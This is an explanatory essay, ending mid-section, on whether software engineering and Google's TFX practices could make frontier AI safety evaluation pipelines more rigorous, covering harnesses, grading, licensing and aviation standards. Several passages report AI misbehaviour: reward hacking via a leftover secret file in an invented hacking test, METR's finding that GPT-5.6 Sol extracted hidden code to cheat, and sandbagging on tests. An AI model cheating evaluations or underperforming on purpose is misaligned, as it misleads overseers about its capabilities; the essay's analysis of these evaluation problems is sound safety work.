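# Does the software engineering path to maturity apply to frontier AI safety evaluation?

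## What is a frontier safety evaluation pipeline, and what would it mean to engineer one?

A frontier safety evaluation tests whether one of the most capable AI models can do something dangerous, or tends to. The dangerous ability might be breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or carrying out AI research without people. Companies run these tests on their own models, governments and independent organisations run others, and the results inform decisions about whether and how to release a model.

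Until a few years ago, such a test was mostly a list of questions that a model answered and someone graded. Current models use tools and can work on one task for hours, so the score also depends on the setup around the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) bases most of its advice on this point. The term "evaluation pipeline" therefore refers to the whole chain that turns a model and a set of tasks into a safety finding: the tasks, the software that runs them, the isolated computers on which the model acts, the grading, the analysis and the report. Engineering a pipeline means building it so that other people can rerun it, check its parts separately, and say how far wrong the finding could be.

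### One evaluation, from question to decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into a small company's network with no human help. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

The team first has to decide what kind of claim it wants to make. OpenAI separates claims about what a model can do when someone tries hard to draw out the ability (called elicitation), claims about how well safeguards withstand an attack, and claims that one model outperforms another. Each kind needs a different test set-up. Here the team wants to know the most the model can do. If it doesn't specify this, it can easily test a version trained to refuse hacking requests and record the refusals as inability.

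Next, the team builds the tasks, which are twelve practice networks. Each is a handful of machines with known weaknesses, and the team puts a secret string of characters on the last machine. A task can break when a missing file or an unreliable service makes its network impossible to take over, and the failure then counts against the model.

The harness is the software that gives the model its prompt and tools, runs it on the tasks and records what it does. It also enforces a budget, which limits how many tokens (fragments of text) the model may read and write before the run stops. With a minimal harness or a small budget, scores understate the model's ability. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on simulated networks, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget,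 so a score from such a test is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

All this happens in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The isolation can fail because the model finds a way out to real computers, or because the team left something inside that should not be there.

The team runs the model ten times on each network because the same model behaves differently each time, even with the same prompt. Ten runs may not reveal a low success rate. If the model had a 5% chance of taking over a given network on each independent try, all ten runs would fail about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). An attacker who made sixty tries would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

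That makes 120 runs to score. A grader can be a program, another model or a person; this one is a short program that checks whether the model has reported the secret string. It passes 30 runs, or 25%. Then two people read the transcripts and find that in 12 of those 30, the model read the string from a backup file that someone had left in the sandbox, without ever taking over the last machine. Evaluators call this reward hacking, which means scoring well by an unintended route instead of doing the task. Counting the 12 runs as failures lowers the success rate to 15%, while excluding them gives 18 out of 108, or just under 17%.

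In the analysis, treating the 120 runs as independent gives the usual 95% interval around the 15% as roughly 9% to 21%. But runs on the same network tend to succeed or fail together, so the interval should be wider, and an analyst who forgets this will overstate the precision of the result.

The developer's policy requires extra safeguards before release for any model that succeeds in 20% of runs or more. Whether this model reaches that threshold depends on what the team does about a backup file. The threshold is also weak because nobody can work out from "20% of runs on practice networks" how many real companies would suffer a break-in. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI companies mostly use thresholds of ability as a stand-in for risk, whereas US aviation rules limit how often the failure itself may happen, with at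 most one per billion flight-hours for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing.

The last stage is the decision, in which managers accept the 15% and release the model with its ordinary safeguards. Three months later, customers are running it in a better harness with ten times the budget, so the finding applies to a system that hardly anyone uses.

The backup file is less contrived than it may look. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR reports a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same harness; in one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The treatment of those runs decided the result:

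| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy, but it based that judgement mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on the figures it had measured.

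### Who runs the pipelines, and what depends on them

Frontier AI developers run their own safety evaluations. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the results guide decisions about whether to add technical safeguards, restrict access, delay a release or investigate further. Companies respond differently when a model crosses a threshold. At Meta, crossing one triggers consequences such as "do not release" or "stop development". At Anthropic and OpenAI, each successive threshold brings in stricter safety and security measures.

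Public institutes also test models, including the UK's AISI and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the American center's staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised doubts about the center's independence. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

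Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test models. Apollo studies whether models deceive or subvert the people in charge of them. Until recently, these organisations often got the finished model shortly before its public release. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. It adds that such testing could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OpenAI's experience supports the argument. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, during which staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access and built new evaluations.

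Some evaluators now work further inside AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors who would work within the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look at training, evaluations and internal use, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assignment to test the pipeline itself by examining how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

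An independent evaluator can be hard to distinguish from a contractor. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early AI audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could in some cases veto publication of bad results. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed these terms itself and reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

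### What "maturity" can mean

People have been calling for a more mature field of evaluation for some years. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) took its stages of maturity from aviation: a nascent field explores, a maturing one has informal norms, and a mature one has formal standards, statistical confidence and techniques that are "ready for law". The essay put evaluation near the first of these stages, with reason, since researchers had found that small changes in prompt formatting could move an open model's accuracy by up to 76 points. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) drew on transport, aerospace and medicines, and called for a single programme to improve measurements and strengthen institutions.

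These schemes group better tools, shared working practices and an accountable profession together, even though a field can get any of these without the others.

Tools are the easiest to see. AISI's evaluation platform Inspect and Stanford's HELM let different teams run the same tests without rewriting all the software. Running the tests is still expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that one pass of HELM over 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in access fees for the commercial models and used 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. Even with excellent tools, a team has to decide how many runs are enough and what to do with a run in which the model cheated.

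Such decisions are part of shared working practice. The public institutes of nine countries and the European Union have a network for comparing methods. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, its members agree that evaluators should fix their objective before they start, report enough for others to repeat the work, give uncertainty estimates, and check quality, for instance by reading transcripts. Discussions in 2025 did not settle how flexible report templates should be, or how much evaluators can publish without helping someone reproduce a dangerous capability. Agreement on these principles also does not mean that evaluators follow them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) says that reproducibility for such claims remains "optional, fragmented, and unstandardised".

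Members of an accountable profession would have to qualify, work to criteria that outsiders can hold them to, and face consequences for negligent findings. Evaluators have little of this so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds no universally accepted set of criteria for auditing frontier AI systems. Six companies have nevertheless agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The dates for the companies' control standards fall in the following January.

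The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation illustrates how unevenly these things develop. METR had an established task suite and a standard method. It published all three estimates and the terms of its access, which is good practice by most standards. Yet it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on. The reverse could also happen. If a government licensed evaluators next year, they would still be working with tasks that contain backup files.

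### The proposal

In its strongest form, the proposal is that safety evaluation could be the next field to benefit from software testing and reliability practices, because it has the same kinds of fault that those practices were good at removing. They made software dependable enough to build industries on, and machine learning platforms then extended them to programs that come out of data as well as code.

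The comparison with software engineering is more than a loose analogy, because most of what went wrong in the invented evaluation was ordinary: a dead service, a leftover file, a budget too small to support the claim, and a statistical shortcut. Engineers have standard remedies for such problems. They can check automatically that every task is solvable, version the tasks and harnesses, record which version produced which score, and withhold results until the checks pass. They can do all of this without a deeper understanding of how models work.

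The machine learning step matters because it answers the objection that software has a precise specification to test against and a model does not. *Towards ML Engineering* (Katsiapis, Karmarkar and colleagues, 2020), a history of Google's machine learning platform TFX, accepts that expectations about a model are "weak contracts", which engineers can check only statistically, but describes a platform that checked them routinely. The paper asks whether applied machine learning could mature as programming had matured into software engineering. It is about machine learning in products and makes no claim about frontier safety evaluation. Others have since applied the idea to AI evaluations in general. For example, the newsletter post *AI Evals = Software Testing + Data Science* urges people who build evaluations to look back at what software testers worked out decades ago, but offers no evidence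 that doing so works.

A LessWrong comment on *We need a science of evals* disputes Apollo's comparison with aviation and raises what is probably the hardest problem for this kind of borrowing from other fields. An aircraft test has to establish a minimum, such as the distance a plane can safely fly. Evaluators of dangerous abilities often want to establish a maximum, the most that anyone could get out of the model. Much software testing resembles the aircraft case, since it checks that a program does what its makers intended. One genuine success proves that a dangerous ability exists, but a thousand failures may mean only that the evaluators did not find the right approach, or that the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Better engineering can rule out failures caused by dead services or small budgets, but it cannot by itself show that the evaluators'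 search was complete.

Katsiapis and colleagues recommended investing in infrastructure and promoting machine learning engineering education. Those steps would improve tools and practices, but they would not make anyone answerable for a finding. The precedent for that part of the path to maturity has to come from the history of software engineering itself.

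## How did software engineering mature, and did it become a licensed profession?

The phrase "software engineering" began as an ambition, because software had little of the theory or practical discipline of older branches of engineering. In October 1968, around 50 computing experts from universities and industry met at a NATO conference in Garmisch, Germany, to discuss why reliable software was so hard to produce. According to The Register's *Cold War comfort on software engineering's birthday* (2008), the proceedings called the phrase "provocative" because it implied that software should have both. In the conference report, *Software Engineering* (edited by Naur and Randell, 1969), one speaker, J. W. Graham, complains that programmers work the way the Wright brothers built aeroplanes, in that they build the whole thing, "push it off the cliff, let it crash ...".

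Histories usually treat the 1968 Garmisch conference as the founding event of software engineering. *Dijkstra's Crisis*, an essay on the history of computing, warns that this consensus is "built on sand" and that historians may be misreading the conference's relationship to what came before and after. The practices that made software dependable mostly came from programmers and companies with an immediate problem to solve, and there is little reason to think they were following a plan from 1968.

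### From version control to continuous integration

One of those problems was losing track of a program's versions. In 1972 Marc Rochkind at Bell Labs wrote the Source Code Control System, which recorded every version of a file, who had changed it and why. Later systems, of which Git (2005) is now the most widely used, let thousands of people change their own copies of a program and merge the results. The other practices depend on version control. A test result is of little use if nobody knows which code produced it, and a team can undo a bad change only if it still has the previous version.

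Testing also became more structured. Programmers first tested small pieces of code in isolation (unit tests) and checked that the tests ran every line at least once (coverage). They also kept a growing set of old tests, including every test that had ever caught a bug, and reran the set after each change (regression tests). *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) describes this as routine on large systems by the mid-1990s. Programmers sent their changes daily or weekly to a central site, which combined them, recompiled the whole system overnight and ran the regression tests. If the tests failed, everyone kept using the previous version, and whoever had caused the error had "an uncomfortable time" until it was fixed.

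Continuous integration is a faster version of the same routine. Advocates of extreme programming, a working method of the late 1990s, told programmers to merge their work at least daily. Today a server typically rebuilds and tests the program within minutes of each change, so a failure points to a small, recent change and nobody has to remember to run the tests. The test run also becomes a validation gate, a check that an artifact (here, a version of the code) must pass before it moves to the next stage.

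There is less evidence that such practices work than their popularity suggests. One of the better studies concerns test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a test that fails, writes the code that makes it pass, and repeats this every few minutes. In 2008 Nachiappan Nagappan of Microsoft and three co-authors compared four teams that worked this way, three at Microsoft and one at IBM, with similar teams that did not. According to InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009), each team and its counterpart worked on the same product, in the same programming languages and under the same higher-level manager, and no team knew it would be studied.

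The researchers compared pre-release defect density, the number of defects relative to the amount of code. *Study on benefits of TDD* reports that it was 39% lower for the IBM team, and 62%, 76% and 91% lower for the Microsoft teams working on Windows, MSN and Visual Studio. Managers estimated that initial development took 15% to 35% longer.

These are large effects, but the Microsoft teams had chosen the practice themselves. Aranda (2012), reviewing *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development*, rates it among the stronger papers on the subject but considers it an open question whether the practice would work as well if managers ordered it. Teams that volunteer for a demanding routine may also be more careful in other ways. Defects before release are only an indirect measure of the problems customers will have. A wider literature review that Aranda cites found moderate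 evidence that the practice improves quality, but inconclusive evidence on productivity. He adds that the evidence on most other software practices also conflicts.

### Why programs became reliable without proof

Tony Hoare, who had spent much of his career on methods for proving mathematically that programs are correct, starts his 1996 paper from a failed 1970s prediction that errors would severely limit the size of programs. The prediction had seemed reasonable because professional code reached customers with between one and ten errors per thousand lines, and any one of them could in principle bring down the whole system. Twenty years later, telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines, and hardly anyone had proved anything about them. Hoare cites an analysis by Mackenzie that attributed only ten or so of several thousand computer-related deaths to software errors, mostly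 wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment.

Hoare credited management, testing, debugging, over-engineering and programming methodology. Good managers made designers defend their work to colleagues before a project could enter its next phase. The contribution of testing was harder to explain, because a test can reveal errors but never show that there are none, a limit that becomes severe when a test result has to justify a release. Hoare explained it by comparison with factory quality control, where a test of a product is really a test of the process that made it. When an item fails, a good factory deals with the item and also looks for the cause in the production line. Hoare also advised teams to design many more tests than they could run and to pick some at random at the last minute, so that programmers in a hurry could not tailor the program to the tests. The same problem can arise in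 AI evaluation when a developer trains a model on the test questions.

Fixing errors one at a time worked surprisingly well, making programs usable even though many errors remained. Hoare's explanation was that a few errors show up immediately while the rest hardly ever do. Customers use even a general-purpose program in repetitive ways, so the errors they are most likely to encounter show up early and programmers remove them. Hoare gave a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose that customers of a stable system report 100 new errors a year, each so rare that it would recur about once in 5,000 years. The code then contains about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 such errors. At 100 repairs a year, it would take 1,000 years to remove 100,000 of them and cut the error rate by 20%.

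That comfort depends on customers using the software in ordinary ways, whereas an attacker looks for the paths that nobody normally takes. A later reply to Hoare on Regehr's blog, also called *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, describes the industry as stuck releasing software and patching it afterwards, while others buy and sell ways to exploit its flaws. Evaluators who want to know what a determined person could get out of a model are closer to the attacker's position than to the telephone customer's.

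Hoare used "over-engineering" to mean deliberate waste, such as checking for a case that should never arise or restarting a whole system to clear an unknown fault. In one embedded system, small programs that looked for implausible records and reset them to safe values increased the average time between crashes from hours to months. In programming methodology, mathematical research had produced rules that programmers adopted without doing any proofs themselves, such as declaring what type of value each variable may hold so that the computer can catch mistakes. He estimated that such ideas took about twenty years to reach practice.

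Hoare's view that ordinary management and testing contributed so much is somewhat more credible because his own specialty was proof. But the paper is an expert's survey of an industry, and Hoare did not try to measure how much each of the five contributed.

### Running a service to a target

He also left out the people who keep systems running. A 2020 blog post about the paper, also titled *How did software get so reliable without proof?*, points out that the paper uses the word "operator" only before "error". Site reliability engineering, which Google started in 2003 and described in a 2016 book, covers much of what he omitted. It puts software engineers in charge of running live services, and they treat reliability as a quantity to measure and manage.

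The team chooses a measure that users care about, such as the share of requests the service answers correctly, and sets a target for it (a "service level objective"). The target is below 100% because the last fraction of a percent is very expensive to achieve and most users would never notice it. The gap between the target and 100% is the error budget, the amount of failure allowed over a given period.

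A hypothetical service that receives 1,000 requests a minute handles 43.2 million in 30 days. With a target of 99.9%, 43,200 of them may fail. Ordinary glitches cause 3,000 failures in the first ten days. Then a faulty release makes half of all requests fail for an hour, which adds another 30,000. That leaves 10,200 for the remaining twenty days, so the team puts off its riskier changes. If a second incident takes the whole service down for 15 minutes, the service exceeds its failure budget by 4,800. Under a policy that everyone accepted beforehand, the team then stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service is back within its target.

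Developers want to release and operators want stability. They settle the argument with the error budget, a number both sides accepted before they knew whom it would favour. This works because failures are frequent enough to count and mild enough to tolerate, and because the team can usually reverse a bad release within minutes. Reactor accidents don't meet these conditions, so an error budget for them would make no sense.

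After the faulty release, the team writes a blameless postmortem, an analysis that looks for faults in the system instead of a person to blame. Suppose an engineer had typed a wrong value into a settings file. The team records what happened minute by minute, then asks why the system accepted the value, why no test caught it, and why recovery took an hour. Each answer should lead to a repair with an owner and a deadline. The team avoids blame because, as John Allspaw argued at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012, engineers who expect punishment will leave out details that others need to prevent a repeat. A licensing board works very differently, because its job includes deciding whether an individual was negligent.

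### How software measures up to Shaw's model

In 1990 Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University published a model of how a craft becomes an engineering discipline, which is still a useful check on claims that software has matured. In the craft stage, virtuosos and talented amateurs work by intuition, pass on what they know casually and waste a lot of material. When demand grows, the craft becomes a commercial practice, in which trained workers follow established procedures and someone tracks costs. Problems that these procedures can't solve then stimulate science. Professional engineering begins when the science is good enough for educated practitioners to design by analysis. *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* (2025) recounts that Shaw thought software could reach this stage through practical, perhaps purely empirical, work to stabilise commercial practice in the short term and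 through basic science in the longer term.

Shaw's slides for a later talk, *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, use bridges as the example. They trace bridge building from the Romans, who learned from failures and repairs, through centuries of rules of thumb. Good theories of forces and of the strength of materials existed by about 1700. Tables of the properties of materials followed by 1750 and the formal analysis of a whole bridge by 1850, but a systematic theory came only around 1950. Shaw illustrates the business of bridges with the Dee Bridge disaster of 1847, when a railway bridge with cast-iron girders collapsed. By her dates, the basic theory was then well over a century old, so a science evidently does not protect anyone until somebody turns it into methods that working designers use.

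Shaw lists four characteristics of engineering: engineers make trade-offs because time, knowledge and resources are limited; they base designs on the best codified knowledge; they can find that knowledge in reference materials; and they can predict how a finished product will behave by analyzing its design. Software clearly meets the first. Shaw's strongest example of the second is software architecture, the study of how the parts of a large program fit together. In the 1990s, researchers named and compared arrangements that programmers had been using informally, and designers can now choose between them for stated reasons. Software does less well on the third. Handbooks come out too slowly, programmers search online forums instead, and there is little guidance on choosing between designs.

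Software engineering is weakest at prediction. Teams usually learn how reliable a program is by building it, testing it and watching it run. Error budgets are a disciplined way of managing unreliability that nobody could predict. On this model, error budgets and continuous integration arguably belong to very good commercial practice, since neither lets a designer calculate in advance that a system will be safe.

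In 2015, Shaw judged that software was not yet fully an engineering discipline, according to InfoQ's *Software – Is it "Engineering" Yet?* (2015). She said it was one in some respects but could not consistently deliver the quality that society expects of engineers. She also said the need for engineering depends on the consequences of failure and whether a person could intervene in time. By that standard, practices good enough for an online shop may be nowhere near good enough for a medical implant.

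### The licence that few engineers wanted

Licensing barely took hold in software engineering in the United States, although the job title is "software engineer" and civil engineering is licensed. David Parnas, one of the field's pioneers, wrote in 2011 that the accurate title for most software engineers would be "Paid Software Developers". Brian Randell, co-editor of the Garmisch report, quotes him in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering* (2018).

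In the United States, individual states license engineers, who then hold the title Professional Engineer. The usual requirements are an accredited degree, an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering, four years' experience, a second exam on professional practice, and references from other licensed engineers. Licensed engineers assume legal liability for their work, and the state can fine them or take away their licence if they work beyond their competence.

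In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers, and its engineering board asked for help designing an exam. The two main American computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, had been working together since 1993 to make software engineering a profession, and now had to decide whether to take part. In May 1999 the ACM's governing council voted to oppose licensing as premature and withdrew from the Texas exam. The ACM stayed in the societies' joint committee to help define the field's body of knowledge, but left in June 2000 because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing.

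*Not Now, Not Like This* sets out the ACM council's position and the reasons for it. The Texas board said its purpose was to assure public safety. An ACM panel concluded that no licence could do this, because nobody knew how to write a test that would ensure that those who passed never endangered the public. There were also no building codes for programs, so a licence would give people a false sense of security. The panel was divided, however. Some members thought that states would license software engineers anyway and that the ACM should help them do it well, while others hoped that licensing would push the field to mature.

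Knight and Leveson, who chaired a second ACM task force on safety-critical software, set out the practical objections to licensing in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002). They noted that the fundamentals exam covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which few computer science students had time to learn. The examiners used only multiple-choice questions because they feared legal challenges, and such questions are an unpromising way to judge whether someone can design a safe system. The most serious problem was that nearly all states exempted engineers who worked for a company, so almost no one who wrote safety-critical software would have needed a licence. Knight and Leveson also worried about malpractice claims, which courts had refused to hear against software engineers because theirs was not a licensed profession. If licensing changed that, they thought, juries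 and insurers might end up deciding what counted as good practice.

Supporters of licensing also had a serious case. Engineering licences were introduced in response to exploding boilers and collapsing bridges. Most clients can't tell a competent expert from an incompetent one, and a licence spares them from having to try. A licensing body can also stop a negligent practitioner from working, which no technical society has the power to do. Parnas, himself a licensed engineer in Canada, argued along these lines and blamed many software failures on developers who had never heard of simple, well-accepted design principles or lacked the discipline to apply them. *Licensing Professional Software Engineers* records that the IEEE backed licensing even as the ACM opposed it.

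The supporters eventually got their exam. From 2007 a group that included the Texas board and the IEEE Computer Society worked on it with NCEES, the council that runs the national engineering exams, and candidates first sat it in 2013. Over its first five sittings it drew 81 people. When NCEES announced in 2018 that it would drop the exam after April 2019, only 19 had registered for that year's sitting. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) compares the number of people who took various exams for the first time in April 2017:

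| Exam | First-time candidates, April 2017 |
|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | 317 |
| Architectural engineering | 90 |
| Industrial and systems engineering | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine engineering | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological engineering | 37 |
| Software engineering | 15 |

Tim Miller, who directed the exams at NCEES, told NSPE that few people with software degrees were taking even the fundamentals exam, and that it is hard to attract candidates when state boards don't regulate the work. The lack of regulation probably matters more. Civil engineers get licences because public authorities will not approve certain designs without a licensed engineer's signature, and no comparable rule existed for software. Anyone who proposes to accredit AI evaluators will have to solve the same problem. Software engineers can still become Professional Engineers by another route, and Collins,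 an engineering dean on IEEE-USA's licensing committee, recommends the computer engineering exam.

Canada took a different course, because its provinces restrict the title "engineer". When the computer science department of Memorial University in Newfoundland started a software engineering programme outside the engineering faculty, engineering bodies took the university to court over the name. In 2001 the national engineering accreditation board approved software engineering programmes at three universities, and by 2002 Ontario had licensed about 300 engineers who specialised in software. Parnas was still dissatisfied, because most of the new licence-holders had trained in other branches of engineering, few had studied computer science, and it remained unclear when a licensed engineer had to control a software project. Canada had regulated the title more effectively than the work, but in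 2023 Alberta changed its law to let people without a licence call themselves software engineers.

### What regulators check instead

Knight and Leveson's task force, which included an expert in certifying aircraft software, listed government oversight, standards, and independent inspection of the software itself among the alternatives to licensing. Aviation already worked that way. An American airliner cannot enter service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design, including the software on board. The programmers need no licence, but their employer has to show that the software meets the FAA's requirements, usually by following DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011 to succeed versions dating back to the early 1980s.

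The work starts with the aircraft. Safety engineers ask what would happen if a given function failed, and the worst plausible result sets the level of the software behind it. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet, and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Required test coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
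| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision taken both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement executed |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

Suppose code deploys a device only if three conditions are all true. Testing every combination would take 2³ = 8 tests. The level A rule instead requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough to show this, one with all three conditions true and three with a different one false each time. The minimum number of tests is usually one more than the number of conditions, while the number of combinations doubles with each condition added, so the rule saves a huge number of tests when a decision has many conditions.

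Most of the objectives concern the process. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code and tests for it, and trace code back to a requirement, so that no code is on the aircraft without a reason. They must also keep every version under control. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to verify much of the work. A team that replaces a human check with a tool may have to show that the tool is trustworthy. This is close to Hoare's account of how software became reliable, except that a regulator can refuse the product if the developer skips a step.

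The FAA still looks for individual competence, but mainly in the people who review the evidence. It appoints qualified engineers, many of whom work for the manufacturers, to examine and approve that evidence on its behalf. Medical device makers follow their own standard, IEC 62304, which also sets stricter requirements when a failure could do more harm. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration consider evidence about the software when they review a device.

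It is hard to tell how much DO-178C has contributed to aviation's safety record, because nobody builds comparable airliners without it. The standard is very good at establishing that software meets its requirements, but its main weakness is that it largely leaves other parts of the safety process to judge whether those requirements are sound. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function did what its requirements specified and repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

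## What did Google's Sibyl and TFX platforms add to software practice?

Aviation's DO-178C standard depends on engineers being able to write down what each piece of flight software has to do. People use machine learning mostly when nobody can do that. For example, no engineer could write rules for which of a million apps a particular phone owner will want. Instead, engineers supply past examples and a training procedure, and the computer uses them to produce a program called a model. Testers can't trace the parts of such a model back to written requirements, because there aren't any. From 2007, Google's engineers had to work out how to do testing, version control and release checks for such programs.

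### Two platforms

Google's first general platform for this work was Sibyl, which started in 2007. It trained fairly simple statistical models on enormous amounts of data. According to Katsiapis and colleagues, it also came with tools for importing and checking data, analysing finished models, and detecting differences between training data and the data a model received in live use. Sibyl was a single integrated product that ran only in Google's data centres, and teams had to adopt all of it to use it.

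Then neural networks became popular. In 2015 Google released TensorFlow, a library flexible enough to build almost any kind of model, but without the production tools that Sibyl had. TFX, short for TensorFlow Extended, combined TensorFlow's flexibility with production tools like Sibyl's. Google launched TFX internally in 2017, released a public version in early 2019, and had retired Sibyl by 2020, after most of Sibyl's work had moved to TFX.

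By 2020, thousands of people at Google's parent company, Alphabet, were using TFX, and hundreds of products relied on it. On a typical day, thousands of pipelines ran and produced tens of thousands of models, which made hundreds of millions of predictions a second. These figures come from the TFX team and measure adoption, not the quality of the models. But they show that the checks described below ran routinely, at a scale where nobody could have inspected each model by hand.

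### Why ordinary software practice was not enough

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) explained why Google's engineers found machine learning systems quick to launch but hard to maintain. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the future upkeep that a quick solution creates.

Programmers normally limit the damage from a change by dividing a program into parts with clear boundaries. A model mixes all its inputs, so a change to one can alter how it uses the others. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose another team's estimate of each customer's age is always five years too high. A model trained on those estimates learns to compensate, so its predictions get worse when the other team, which may not know the model exists, corrects the error.

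A compiler can list which parts of a program depend on which, but engineers had few comparable tools for data. Sculley and colleagues describe a company that changes its product numbering and leaves both the old and new numbers in a model's inputs. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model starts to fail because it still relied on them for some products. Thresholds can also go wrong, such as when an engineer chooses the score above which a filter marks an email as spam, and the old cut-off no longer suits the model after it retrains on new data.

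The paper also estimates that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue" that moves data in and out. That estimate is a guess based on experience, and the paper as a whole reports lessons from practice without measuring how common the problems are. The TFX platform was meant to replace this kind of glue. Baylor, Breck and colleagues (2017) say in *TFX* that teams had been writing their own glue for each product, and that replacing it with shared components cut the time to get a model into production from months to weeks.

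### A changed field goes through the pipeline

A hypothetical app store illustrates how the components fit together. The store trains a model every day on the last ten days of visits and uses it to choose which apps to show each visitor.

A component called ExampleGen imports the visits, converts them to a common format and sets some aside for evaluation. StatisticsGen then calculates how many records contain each field, along with the field's average, spread and most common values. From these summaries SchemaGen drafts a schema, which specifies each field's type, how often it must be present and which values it may take. Engineers correct the draft and maintain it as they would code. In this store, one field records how long a visitor spent on a page, and the schema requires a whole number of seconds between 0 and 3,600. The average is 40 seconds, with a standard deviation (a measure of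 spread) of 30.

One night another team changes its logging software, and the field now arrives in milliseconds. Every record still has a whole number in that field, so nothing crashes. But ExampleValidator, which compares new data with the schema, reports that nearly every value is above the maximum. The pipeline stops before training, the store keeps using yesterday's model, and an engineer asks the logging team what happened.

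Without that check, the data would have gone to Transform, which turns raw fields into numbers that suit a model. A common method is to subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation. With the normal standard deviation of 30 seconds, a 40-second visit and an 80-second visit end up 40/30, or about 1.3, units apart. If one day in ten is recorded in milliseconds, the average rises to (9 × 40 + 40,000)/10 = 4,036 and the standard deviation to roughly 15,300, which leaves the same two visits less than 0.003 units apart. Trainer would then have fitted a model to data that had lost almost all of a useful signal.

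Later checks might well have missed this error, because the records set aside for evaluation come from the same ten days and contain it too. Baylor and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the training data accidentally includes the answer the model is supposed to predict. The model then passes its evaluation easily but fails in live use, where the answer isn't available.

ExampleValidator also suggests fixes for each anomaly, and one option is always to change the schema to accept the new data. That would be right if the store had added a new category of apps, but here it would stop the alert and let the millisecond values through. The software cannot distinguish the two cases, so the protection still depends on a person who knows or finds out why the field changed.

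Data validation also depends on people continuing to read the alerts. Baylor and colleagues found that users tended to switch off data checks that raised too many false alarms or that they couldn't understand. An engineer can act more easily on "value out of range" than on an alert that an abstract measure of distance between two distributions has crossed a limit. False alarms remained a problem elsewhere. In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) reported a new method that, in a case study at another large technology company, improved precision (the share of alerts that were real) by an average factor of 2.1 over an earlier one.

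### How a model gets its blessing

After Trainer produces a model, Evaluator tests it on the records set aside. Suppose the store measures quality by AUC, which here is the probability that the model ranks an app the visitor installed above one the visitor ignored. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The team sets a fixed minimum of 0.75, and the model now in use scores 0.81.

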